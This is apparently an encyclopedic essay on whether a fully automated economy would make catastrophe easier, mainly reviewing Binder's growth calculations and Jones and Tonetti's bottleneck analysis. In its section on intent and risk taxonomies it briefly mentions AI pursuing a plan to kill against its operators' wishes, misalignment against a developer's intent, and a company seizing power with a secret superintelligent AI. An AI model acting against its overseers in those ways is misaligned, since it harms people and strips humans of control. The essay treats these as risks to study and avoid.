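# Fully automated economies and the catastrophes they are said to make possible

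## What a fully automated economy is and why it is called dangerous

A fully automated economy is one in which machines can do every task that production requires, from mining to office work, at a cost no higher than human labour. No such economy exists. The idea interests people who study growth because output has always depended on workers, and nobody can manufacture workers. It worries some writers on AI risk because anyone who wanted to do harm on a very large scale has so far needed the cooperation of many other people, such as soldiers, engineers, clerks or taxpayers, who could refuse. If machines did the work, someone who wanted to do such harm would no longer need their cooperation.

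The chain that turns iron ore into a van begins at a mine, and some mines already use trucks that drive themselves. At the Roy Hill mine in Australia, 78 converted haul trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes of material, according to company figures in The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). Many people still work around such trucks. A gold mine in Western Australia began running six of them without safety drivers in July 2026, but only on the day shift. The supplier's press release, EACON's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026), mentions a site team training for night work and a growing local support staff. Evans (2026), in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*, describes operators across the country redefining jobs and retraining workers.

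From the mine, the ore goes to a steelworks, the steel to a parts factory, the parts to an assembly line and the van to a buyer. Machines do much of the heavy and repetitive work. People set them up, repair them, check their output and deal with unforeseen problems. Setup has been expensive. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that industrial arms have had more precision and force than human arms for over half a century, but they could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. If the chain were fully automated, robots would also repair the trucks, build the next steelworks and make more robots.

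### Full automation and self-sufficient production

Full automation is easily confused with self-sufficient production. Full automation is a claim about the whole economy, and it includes a price test. Production is self-sufficient if a set of mines, power plants, factories and data centres within the economy can run, repair and copy itself without human work or outside supplies.

An industrial core of that kind does not need babysitters or singers. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, works from official accounts of what each industry buys from every other, a method that the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Binder calculates that the fastest-growing machine economy would produce machinery, materials, energy and factories, and concludes that its growth does not depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. If people will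 always prefer a human nurse, that is a decent reason to doubt full automation but not self-sufficient production.

In another respect, self-sufficiency is harder to achieve, because a country could automate every workplace it has and still depend on imported chips. The price of robots matters less, though. A firm will keep its workers if robots are more expensive, but a government that wants to be free of its workers or its trading partners might run robots at a loss.

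Binder's route to either condition is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost. He reasons that a system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. As of August 2026 he thought current systems were not close to this, and his attempts to automate his own job had failed. There may also be a long middle stage. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* puts a period of "AI-directed human labour" before the fully autonomous robot factories, in which people still do the manual work and AI tells them how. During that period, a monstrous order would still need people to carry it out.

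### The argument as premises

The case that all this makes catastrophe easier usually arrives as a story. Underneath the stories there are five premises.

1. **Production can run without people.** If even a few tasks still need human hands, the people who do them can stop work. The section on whether every necessary task can be automated tests this.
2. **It can grow fast.** Binder's estimate is that physical output could double roughly every year. The next section examines that figure.
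3. **The need for many cooperating people has been a check on great harm.** The sections on seizing power and on people whose work is no longer needed look at the historical record.
4. **Someone can capture the machines, or buy the use of them.** Three sections take this up: one on weapons ordered from automated laboratories and factories, one on attacks against an economy run by a few AI systems, and one on states and companies that supply themselves.
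5. **No institution replaces the lost check.** The section on competition and law tests this.

They are not equally important. Fast growth, for instance, is not strictly necessary, since an automated economy that grew at 3 per cent a year would need no more workers than one that doubled every year. Faster growth leaves everyone less time to respond and gives whoever starts early a bigger advantage. At Binder's rate, a two-year lead means four times the production.

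The argument depends mostly on the claim about cooperation, to which Binder devotes one paragraph. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, he writes, and that need has helped keep them accountable. This is plausible but incomplete, because the leaders behind the wars and genocides of the twentieth century found all the helpers they needed. The defensible version of the claim is that some harmful projects failed, or never started, because too many people would have refused to take part. Estimating how many would require historical evidence, which a scenario cannot provide.

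The claim that nothing will replace the check poses a different difficulty because it is a negative. Audits, divided ownership, courts, or rival machines controlled by others might each replace part of the check, and the argument holds only if all of them fall short.

The chance that all the premises are true also falls faster than intuition suggests as premises are added. If, for illustration, each of the five had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 17 per cent, which is still not negligible for a catastrophe.

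Some of the dangers on the same lists depend on far fewer than five premises. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI would give a "disturbed loner" who cannot release a plague today the capability of a PhD virologist, as quoted in The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026). Such a person needs expertise and somewhere to do the work, but not an automated steel industry. So a good argument about bioterrorism is not automatically a good argument about full automation, or vice versa.

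### Whose decision, and whose intent

Misuse is used broadly here to mean catastrophic harm that results from what people decide to do with AI that follows their instructions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) counts both deliberately building weapons and recklessly deploying AI without adequate safeguards as misuse. The web page *Risk Areas*, which summarises a report on AI safety and security, uses the word only for cases where a user instructs the system to cause harm. It has separate headings for mistakes, structural harms in which no single agent is at fault, and misalignment, where the AI takes actions that it knows its developer did not intend.

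Part of the confusion goes away if one asks separately whether anyone intended the harm and whether it came from humans, AI or some mixture. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, does roughly this, treating intent and source as separate dimensions. Suppose a company rushes out an untested system that wrecks a country's payments network. On the broad definition this is misuse, because people made the decision, but it is also harm that no one intends. The broad definition of misuse does not cover an AI that pursues a plan to kill against its operators' wishes.

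Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort by intent alone. Omnicide is their word for an event that kills all or almost all humans. Their decision tree starts by asking whether an intent to kill lay behind the event. If not, the omnicide is unintentional. If so, it belongs to whoever held the intent, in this order:

- states
- institutions, such as companies
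- individuals
- AI itself

The five categories cover every possible case. They can overlap, so an event goes into the first category that fits. If a state starts a war and an AI finishes it, the war is therefore attributed to the state. If an attacker intends to kill only one population but nearly everyone dies, the result still counts as intentional, on the model of the legal doctrine of transferred intent.

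Each branch comes with an invented story. Four of the five stories include machines that can supply themselves, or come close to it. The exception is the story about individuals, which fits the earlier point about the loner and the plague.

The tree is designed to assign responsibility and counts only killing, which leaves gaps when it is used for other purposes. It excludes an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately with AI in place of human supporters, if the population survives. It also excludes gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as machines replace human participation, until people start to die of it. The tree assigns no probabilities. Critch and Tsimerman present the events as possibilities that people can work to avoid, and call none of them inevitable. Scenarios of this kind are illustrations, not forecasts, because a story can show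 that a chain of events is coherent, but each detail that makes it more vivid also makes that exact story less likely.

### Martin's ratings

Martin (2024) gives numerical estimates in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with suffering on a very large scale. He started from a 2019 survey in which Clarke and colleagues asked researchers to divide their probability among several kinds of AI catastrophe. Going by the median answers, about 40 per cent went to war, misuse and "other", the categories that did not involve an AI takeover. The respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 out of 7.

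Martin regrouped this neglected 40 per cent by outcome. War covers human conflicts that escalate with AI's help. Totalitarianism covers a bad value system gaining lasting control over most of humanity. Decay, the loosest category, covers a society that grows fragile or in which dangerous weapons spread, without a single decisive war or takeover. A fourth group, futures that are pleasant on the surface but much worse than they could have been, has question marks instead of ratings.

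Thirteen scenarios each received a plausibility score and a severity score from 1 to 10. Plausibility is how likely the scenario is, and severity is how likely it would be to end in existential catastrophe, an irreversible loss of humanity's long-term potential.

| Category | Scenario | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | Unreliable AI systems in use everywhere | 7 | 2 |
| Decay | One AI company too powerful to regulate | 6 | 3 |
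| Decay | A cyberattack cascades through an automated economy | 4 | 4 |
| Decay | Mass addiction to AI entertainment and companions | 3 | 4 |
| Decay | AI persuasion spreads ideologies that glorify suffering | 2 | 8 |
| Decay | Cheap weapons of mass killing reach many small groups | 5 | 8 |
| Totalitarianism | China conquers the world with an AI lead | 2 | 6 |
| Totalitarianism | A coalition spreads a totalitarian ideology by propaganda and trade | 3 | 5 |
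| Totalitarianism | Emergency surveillance in democracies becomes permanent | 3 | 4 |
| Totalitarianism | Mass unemployment leaves most people without leverage | 6 | 4 |
| Totalitarianism | A company takes over with a secret superintelligent AI | 3 | 4 |
| War | The US and China fight with weapons worse than nuclear ones | 4 | 9 |
| War | A false alarm from an AI monitor starts a NATO–Russia nuclear war | 5 | 7 |

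Martin concludes that war is the biggest threat, with high severity and moderate plausibility. He calls totalitarianism implausible but fairly severe, and decay plausible but much less severe. His scores only partly match these descriptions. Averaged by category, decay is as plausible as war (4.5 each) and slightly more severe than totalitarianism (4.8 against 4.6). Martin treats the spread of cheap weapons as an exception within decay. Without it, the averages match his order of severity, but decay is still no more plausible than war.

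It would be unfair to make too much of this, because Martin warns that the scores are "not based on rigorous evidence or analysis". They record initial intuition and judgement, and he meant them to show which scenarios deserve more work. His better argument for putting war first is that large wars have happened, which gives a lower bound on the risk, whereas totalitarian states have been rare and a global one has never existed.

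The plausibility scores are also conditional on a world ten to twenty years ahead in which factories in rich countries run almost without people, although most work still involves someone collaborating with AI tools. In that world, AI has developed over years and mostly does what its operators want. A 6 out of 10 therefore doesn't measure how likely factories are to become that automated.

The mass unemployment scenario, one of those with a 6, comes closest to the argument about lost leverage. Even here, Martin has to assume that elected governments have almost no power or that special interests have captured them to an unprecedented degree, because a small amount of redistribution in a vastly larger economy would otherwise prevent the poverty he describes.

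## How fast an economy without human workers could grow

Economies grow slowly today partly because the number of workers grows slowly. When everyone in a country already has a job, more factories add little to output, just as a second excavator adds little at a quarry with one driver. According to Binder, people consume about four-fifths of what the economy now produces, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment. In standard growth theory, a rich country has to keep finding better methods if it is to produce more per person.

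If factories could make workers as well as machines, this limit would disappear. Twice as many factories with twice as many robots would produce about twice as much, at least until some raw material ran short. The speed of growth would then depend on how long the equipment takes to make more equipment.

Economists usually approach this possibility through a few large aggregates such as "labour" and "capital". *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives three main reasons why AI might speed up world growth about tenfold. First, an AI workforce would scale with investment, which could bring back increasing returns to scale. This means that if all inputs to production double, including the number of minds looking for new ideas, output more than doubles. Second, the workforce could expand very quickly. Third, automating many tasks in a short period would greatly increase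 output. Binder's calculation relies on weaker assumptions, namely that doubling the inputs exactly doubles the output and that nobody has any new ideas.

### The growth rate for one good

Suppose an economy makes only one good, a universal metal part that can serve as raw material, machine tool or robot. Making each unit uses up *a* units of material. Producing one unit a year also requires *k* units of installed equipment, and a fraction *d* of that equipment wears out each year.

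From each unit of output, *a* goes straight back into production and *dk* replaces worn-out equipment. Whatever remains can become new equipment. Since each extra unit of yearly output needs *k* units of equipment, output grows at the rate

*g* = (1 − *a* − *dk*)/*k* = (1 − *a*)/*k* − *d*

With the invented values *a* = 0.5, *k* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.1, production uses up half of the output, replacement takes another 0.07, and 0.43 remains. Dividing by 0.7 gives a growth rate of 0.61 a year. This rate is continuously compounded, so the doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by 0.61, or about 1.1 years.

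The same economy would grow slowly if people consumed most of the surplus. If households consumed 0.41 of each unit of output, only 0.02 would remain for new equipment, and growth would be about 3 per cent a year. An economy can therefore grow slowly even if its equipment could, in principle, copy itself within a couple of years. Growth is also very sensitive to *k*. If each unit of output required twice as much equipment, growth would fall from 0.61 to 0.26, and the economy would take 2.7 years to double.

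### The growth rate for many industries

Industries in a real economy depend on each other in loops. Steelworks need electricity, power stations need turbines, and turbines need steel. Input-output analysis tracks all these purchases at once. Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables. The entries for aluminium, for example, record how much electricity, ore and machining go into each dollar of metal. The method has had some success in forecasting. In 1945 Leontief used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

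With many goods, the single numbers become tables. Let *x* be the list of what each industry produces in a year. Let *A* be the table of materials, *B* the table of equipment and *D* the table of yearly replacement, all per dollar of output. If every industry grows at the same rate *g* and nobody consumes anything, then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Each line of this equation is a budget for one good. Steel output, for instance, has to equal the steel used in other products, in replacing worn-out structures, and in building new ones. Both *g* and the mix of industries *x* are unknown, and they have to balance all the budgets at once.

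Mathematicians call this an eigenvalue problem. Multiplying a list of numbers by a table usually changes their proportions, but a few lists, called eigenvectors, keep their proportions and only grow or shrink by a factor called the eigenvalue. Here the eigenvector is the mix of industries that can expand together without running short of anything, and the eigenvalue gives the growth rate. For tables of this kind, a theorem by Perron and Frobenius guarantees that only one such mix has positive output in every industry. Its growth rate is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its output.

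The inverse, 1/*g*, is the number of years the economy would need to build a complete second set of its own equipment if its output stayed constant. In the one-good example, this is 1.6 years. Output doubles sooner because new equipment starts working before the set is complete.

### Binder's calculation

Binder applied the method to the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used the 2017 tables, the most recent ones, which cover 398 industries. He added official figures on the equipment and buildings each industry owns, and about $7 trillion of roads, waterworks and public power systems that private firms depend on.

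The tables are less detailed than they look, because figures for how much equipment an industry needs exist for only about 70 broad groups. A chip factory, for example, gets the same value as the average electronics manufacturer. This matters because the answer depends heavily on *k*. With such broad groups, the tables could also miss a shortage of some highly specialised machine, such as those that print the most advanced chips. Binder doubts that chips would hold growth back much, since they make up a small part of the equipment, but he has not investigated this in detail.

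If labour cost nothing and factories ran as they do now, the US economy could grow at a rate of 0.61 a year. But many factories stand idle at night and at weekends, so Binder also calculated growth at three higher levels of use. At "full production", plants keep their present shifts but leave no machine idle. At "emergency" use, they run day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, with realistic stops for maintenance. The theoretical maximum is 168 hours a week without stops. He expects a robot economy to operate between emergency use and the maximum, because robots could do maintenance faster than people, but tools would still wear out and machines would still have to cool.

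Binder assumes that a mass-produced humanoid robot costs $30,000. A robot that does $30 worth of work an hour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. For computing, he uses Carlsmith's rough 2020 estimate that a million billion operations a second might be enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and could then replace about 130 workers, because people work only about 2,000 hours a year. That is a little over $3,000 of computing equipment per worker.

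With these costs included, growth at current use falls only from 0.61 to 0.56. If both robots and computing were ten times as expensive, it would fall to 0.33. Binder writes in his essay that a tenfold increase "would not impact the growth rate significantly", which is hard to reconcile with a drop of about 40 per cent. Even so, the economy would still double every two years, which is extraordinary. The plausible range around Carlsmith's estimate spans four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold test covers only part of it.

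An economy growing this fast would have a very different mix of industries from the present one. Machinery would rise from 1.1 per cent of output to 17 per cent, construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. Robot manufacturing would take up only 1.4 per cent, and most of the work would go into making the same kinds of heavy equipment that factories make now.

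Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables of 45 industries. The average is 0.54 a year, with 0.39 for Germany and 0.68 for France. This average excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data are unreliable. The United States figure on these tables is also 0.54, so the result does not depend on anything peculiar to American industry.

### Mining, delays and consumption

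The estimate falls as Binder adds factors that would slow a real economy. Each row below includes everything in the rows above it, and the figures are annual growth rates.

| What the calculation includes | Current use | Full production | Emergency use | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
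| Mining and fuel that need twice the equipment | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder's range for the growth rate of a robot economy is 0.59 to 0.95 a year before consumption, which means the economy would double every nine to fourteen months. The range falls to 0.32 to 0.57 after consumption, or a doubling every 1.2 to 2.2 years. If factories ran only as much as they do now, a doubling would take about three years.

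Scarcer metals would slow growth only slightly. Miners use the best deposits first, and the average copper ore has fallen from about 2 per cent metal in 1900 to about 0.5 per cent. When the metal content halves, miners must dig up and crush twice as much rock for the same amount of metal. But mining is a small part of the economy, the fast-growing mix is mostly steel, and iron ore is plentiful. Binder estimates that more expensive metals would reduce growth by only about 0.02 a year, even without substitutes such as aluminium wiring. Scarcer oil and gas would slow growth far more. If they required ten times as much equipment per barrel, growth at emergency use would fall from 0.79 to 0.41.

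The faster an economy can grow, the more delays hold it back. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, an economy becomes almost five times as large in two years, and steel in an unfinished factory contributes nothing to that growth. In the one-good example, a six-month delay between making equipment and using it would lower growth from 0.61 to about 0.48.

Binder assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for other equipment. The average delay for a building is shorter than its construction time because builders commit materials gradually, and the last ones arrive just before the opening. Six months therefore corresponds roughly to a one-year construction project. This seems reasonable for ordinary factories, most of which take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Slower projects would reduce growth more. With an average delay of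 two years for buildings and none for equipment, growth at emergency use would fall from 0.79 to 0.49.

How much consumption slows growth depends on what people want, which can't be read from a table. Binder uses a model that goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey, in which a planner chooses between consuming now and consuming more later. The planner chooses a growth rate of (*g* − *ρ*)/*η*. Here *ρ* is how much less the planner values consumption for each year of waiting, including the chance that a disaster prevents it, and *η* is how quickly additional consumption loses value as people get richer. Binder's results correspond to *ρ* = 0.1 and *η* = 1.5. With these values, the planner would reinvest slightly more than half of the surplus, a far larger share than people put into new capacity today.

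The choice of starting point also explains why two of his published figures differ. In the essay, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. That is twice a ten-month doubling time, which is about right at emergency use without more expensive fuel or delays. Starting from 0.59 instead gives a doubling time of about 28 months at the same reinvestment rate.

### Starting from the present economy

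All of these rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States has too many restaurants and hospitals for that, and not enough machine-tool factories. To see how long the change would take, imagine a group of investors who put a fixed share *s* of national output into a separate, fully automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. If *Y* is the yearly output of the existing economy, the capital *K* of the new sector grows by *gK* + *sY* a year, so after *t* years

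*K* = (*sY*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If *c* is the ratio of capital to yearly output, this happens when *K* = *cY*, and the first doubling takes

*T* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gc*/*s*)

With *g* = 0.6 and *c* = 3, chosen here as round numbers, investing 13 per cent of output gives a first doubling after 4.5 years. Binder reports about five years for this share, which is roughly what Americans now invest in buildings and equipment. Cutting the invested share *s* has a modest effect because *s* appears only inside a logarithm. Investing only 0.1 per cent would still give a first doubling after about twelve years.

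He then modelled the change industry by industry, using a simplified table of 71 sectors and a planner who keeps everyone's consumption at today's level. Industries grow at different speeds, so he uses energy production as a rough measure of the economy's overall size. Machinery and metals double within months. Energy grows more slowly because it already makes up a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of equipment. At emergency use, energy production doubles after 2.4 years and again 1.4 years later. With a half-year construction delay and half of output going to investment, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next 2.3.

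So the yearly doubling would begin some time after AI first became able to do all the work. A two-year lead at the start would give much less than the fourfold advantage it gives later. For a while, the automated economy would also need more human help than before. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers and the prices of physical goods to rise, and says more people may work in factories while the boom lasts.

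The model probably makes this period look smoother than it would be. It assumes a planner who knows from the first day that automation works and never builds the wrong factory. Real investors would hesitate, and early robot factories would have problems to fix. But a country that had already automated much of its industry by then would have less left to rebuild. Binder mentions both possibilities and does not try to estimate their combined effect.

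### Faster estimates

Using the methods of 2017 is conservative in one way, because firms chose them when workers were expensive and someone had to be able to reach every valve by hand. Binder also estimated growth with different methods, using technology that exists or has existed, and got a rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

He is most confident about removing things that exist only for employees, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Making this change and modelling construction delays in more detail gives a rate of 0.88 a year. Bringing ordinary factories closer to the productivity of the best ones raises the rate a little further. Equipment could also be cheaper and flimsier, since there is little use in making a machine last 30 years when an economy doubling every year would grow more than a billionfold in that time. If robot labour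 is cheap, it also makes sense to use more of it and less machinery. Combining all four changes gives a rate of 1.28 to 1.41 a year.

Old production methods would allow even faster growth. Binder calculates that the free-labour growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947. Firms spent those decades replacing workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also *k*. He imagines a steel mill from 1947 with fifty workers and one from 2017 with five workers and far more machinery. If robots did the workers' jobs, the old mill could be the better investment. If each comparable industry used the cheapest of its production methods from five different years, and the other changes were made as well, the rate would rise to between 1.69 and 1.84.

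These figures are less reliable than the original 0.61. They extrapolate from the effects of small changes in wages to an almost complete collapse in the cost of labour, and only 97 of the 398 industries have products similar enough to compare across the decades. Binder also didn't recalculate how fast resources would run out. An economy that doubled every six months would use up its cheap oil in a year or two.

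Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages: AI directs human workers, then robot factories build more robots, then nanotechnology makes copying much faster. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots building robots with existing technology would double in number in about a year. Binder's calculation, which leaves out the first stage, gives a similar figure. The agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic of machines and materials, but it is not evidence about whether machines will be able to do all the work, because both estimates assume they will.

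Some estimates go much further. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* argues that an economy that doubled every few months might be a conservative guess, because some complex organisms copy themselves within days. Organisms do build themselves from simple ingredients, but an economy also has to build things like chip factories and power lines. Binder tried to estimate an upper limit by looking only at energy. He designed a thin, short-lived solar power system that could double, along with its factories, in ten days to a month. It depends on a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and the rest of the economy might not grow as fast.

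### Oil, electricity and heat

With existing methods, oil would be the first resource to limit growth. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels so far, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that about a third of the extracted oil went into building what now exists. Doubling the economy's capital would take another 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned along the way. A fivefold increase would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, which is more than remains. If capital doubled every year, an economy that kept using oil as it does today would therefore run short in its second or third year.

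Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal much longer, with terrible effects on the climate. The alternative is to electrify nearly everything, which Binder estimates would raise demand for electricity by about 40 per cent.

Electrification would slow growth more than his summary suggests. A solar plant today takes about 1.6 years to produce as much as went into it, counting all the indirect inputs, so an economy that ran on such plants could not grow faster than about 0.64 a year even if nothing else required any inputs. At emergency use, solar power with four hours of batteries, at the prices expected for 2030, would allow a growth rate of 0.45, and nuclear power would allow 0.50. Neither figure accounts for delays or consumption. Yet the table above shows 0.70 at emergency use in the row for more expensive mining and fuel, which is meant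 to include the switch to renewable power.

Starting from 0.45 and adjusting for delays and consumption much as Binder does gives roughly 0.2 a year, or a doubling every three to four years. This rough estimate might be too pessimistic, because a real grid would mix several sources and battery prices keep falling. But it might also be too optimistic, because four hours of batteries would not get a solar grid through the night, as Binder acknowledges. For an economy that used present-day technology without fossil fuels, a doubling time of three or four years seems a better guess than one year.

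Waste heat would eventually limit growth. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. The summary of Shulman's interview at 80,000 Hours calls this the hardest physical limit to engineer around. Humanity now uses about 18 terawatts, or 0.035 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Seven doublings of energy use would raise this to 4.5 watts per square metre, slightly more than the extra warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels add less heat because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway, but they need space. By Binder's figures, panels on all the Earth's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings from today's energy use.

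Growth at this speed could not last more than a decade or so on Earth. This limit does little to ease concerns about what people might do with the output, because seven doublings would make the economy 128 times as large.

### Who would want the output

The von Neumann calculation has no customers. All the steel goes into machines that make more steel and more machines, which raises the question of who would pay for them. Ordinary needs might provide enough demand for the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. But people who have lost their wages can't buy much, however cheap things become, so this demand exists only if they own some of the machines or receive a share of the income.

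After that, somebody has to want factories for their own sake, or want something that uses almost unlimited material, such as weapons. An owner who wants this doesn't need customers if the machines already make everything the next machines require, because the owner can keep the output. Competition between countries might push them to invest this way even if their citizens would rather consume. The highest growth rates are thus most plausible where a few people decide what to build, and people who write about coups and war worry about the same cases.

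### Possible or likely

Some economists object to the kind of growth model behind such forecasts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises Davidson and also Erdil and Besiroglu for relying on endogenous growth theory, especially a model in which output is proportional to capital. It predicts that AI will speed up scientific and technological progress, but its growth forecast is orders of magnitude lower than theirs.

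The one-good formula above has the same structure as that model. In both, output is proportional to equipment and nothing becomes scarce. Spreading the calculation over 398 industries makes the proportions much more realistic, because they come from what businesses bought in 2017 rather than from a theorist's guess, but they are still fixed. Scarcity of oil, land or anything else therefore has to be added afterwards as a correction. Binder has done this with some care for minerals and fuel, but not for shortages of suitable building sites or refusals of planning permission.

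Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast episode with Binder, describes the yearly doubling as a result that holds even under heavy regulation. This is true in a limited sense, because the tables include the cost of any chimney filters the law required in 2017 but leave out power plants that never received a permit and the time successful applicants spent waiting before building.

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a repost of the episode with a short comment, Grilo (2026) thinks that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood", which seems right.

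The von Neumann growth rate is a maximum for given methods, and Binder doesn't estimate the probability of the full automation it requires. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. He grants that they may be right, but says this is a claim about technology, not economics.

His reply is effective against the view that a shortage of metal or machinery would keep growth at 3 per cent even if machines could do all the work. It is less effective against the view that governments would refuse permits, owners would choose to consume rather than invest, or buyers would run out of money. These obstacles are not technological, and any of them could keep an automated economy far below its maximum.

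## Whether every necessary task can be automated

Every growth rate Binder calculated assumes that machines can do all the work. Economists who expect slower growth usually reply that a few exceptions would be enough to hold growth back. If robots could make car bodies for nothing but only people could fit the wiring, the number of finished cars would depend on how many people fit wiring. Fitting the wiring would then be a bottleneck task, one that still needs people and limits total output however cheap the other tasks become.

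The elasticity of substitution between tasks determines how tight the limit is. It measures how easily extra output from one task can make up for a lack of another, and is defined as the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. At zero, the proportions are fixed, just as a car needs four wheels even if wheels cost nothing. Between zero and 1, extra output from abundant tasks helps less and less, and total output stays finite as long as any task is scarce. At 1 or above, an unlimited supply of one task is enough to make total output unlimited.

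### An example with 95 free tasks

In a hypothetical economy, 100 equally important tasks have one worker each and are needed in fixed proportions. If AI makes 95 of the tasks free and unlimited but the workers stay where they are, output does not change, because the other five tasks still produce only what they did before. If all 100 workers move to those five tasks, each task has 20 workers instead of one, and output rises 20-fold.

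For an elasticity *σ* between zero and 1, economists use an average in which the scarcest tasks count most. They raise each task's output to the power −*r*, where *r* = (1 − *σ*)/*σ*, take the mean of the 100 results, and raise that mean to the power −1/*r*. A task with unlimited output adds nothing to the mean, so only five terms remain. If nobody moves to those five tasks, total output is 20^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)) times what it was before. If everybody moves, it is 20 times that.

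| Elasticity | Growth in output if workers stay | Growth in output if all workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20-fold |
| 0.2 | 2.1-fold | 42-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

At low elasticities, it matters more whether people can change jobs than whether one task can stand in for another.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the most detailed attempt to apply this to a real economy. They call bottleneck tasks "weak links" and set the elasticity at 0.3. Studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers almost always find a value below 1, and the survey they rely on argues for an average of 0.3. Those estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be no higher. Spending on computers also suggests a low elasticity. A chip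 now has about 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computing equipment has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would have risen.

*The Future of Labor* (2021), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, gives a much higher elasticity of 3.8 between workers and automation equipment among Chinese firms that were automating. This doesn't contradict Jones and Tonetti, whose figure measures substitution between tasks rather than between workers and machines. For example, a robot may be an excellent substitute for a welder even though welding can't substitute for painting.

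With an elasticity *σ* of 0.3, even very large gains in one area add little to output. If tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP become free and unlimited and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)). Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would add less than 1 per cent. Jones and Tonetti take cognitive work to be a third of GDP, so making it free and unlimited would add 18 per cent.

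"Nothing else changes" means that the lawyers and programmers never take other jobs. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs, doubling the workforce there and doing the work equally well, the same formula with the same elasticity would give a gain of about 48 per cent. This is still modest for a world with infinite free thinking, because the existing machines and buildings would now limit output. An automated industry, however, would make more of both.

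### The record since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also estimated how much automation has contributed to growth so far. They looked at total factor productivity, which rises when output grows by more than additional workers and equipment can explain. In American private business it grew by 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023. To explain this growth, they needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade, which nobody has ever recorded. They therefore used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one.

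By this measure, machines did 33 per cent of tasks in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. Each year, machines took over an average of about 1.7 per cent of the tasks that people still did. At that pace, the share of tasks left to people halves about every 40 years.

Handing a task to a machine doesn't immediately raise productivity, because a firm switches when the machine and the worker cost the same. The benefit comes later, because machines get better at their tasks faster than people get better at theirs, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year according to Jones and Tonetti's estimates. If firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never given them any new tasks, at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

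That 87 per cent depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. In a January draft that used an elasticity of 0.5, Jones and Tonetti put the loss at 134 per cent, meaning productivity would have fallen without further automation. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes "around half" of past growth to automation. ChatGPT's answers matter even more than the elasticity. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the lower bound on the machines' yearly advantage drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, leaving little of the result. In January, Jones and Tonetti called ChatGPT's estimates the key "weak link" in their own work.

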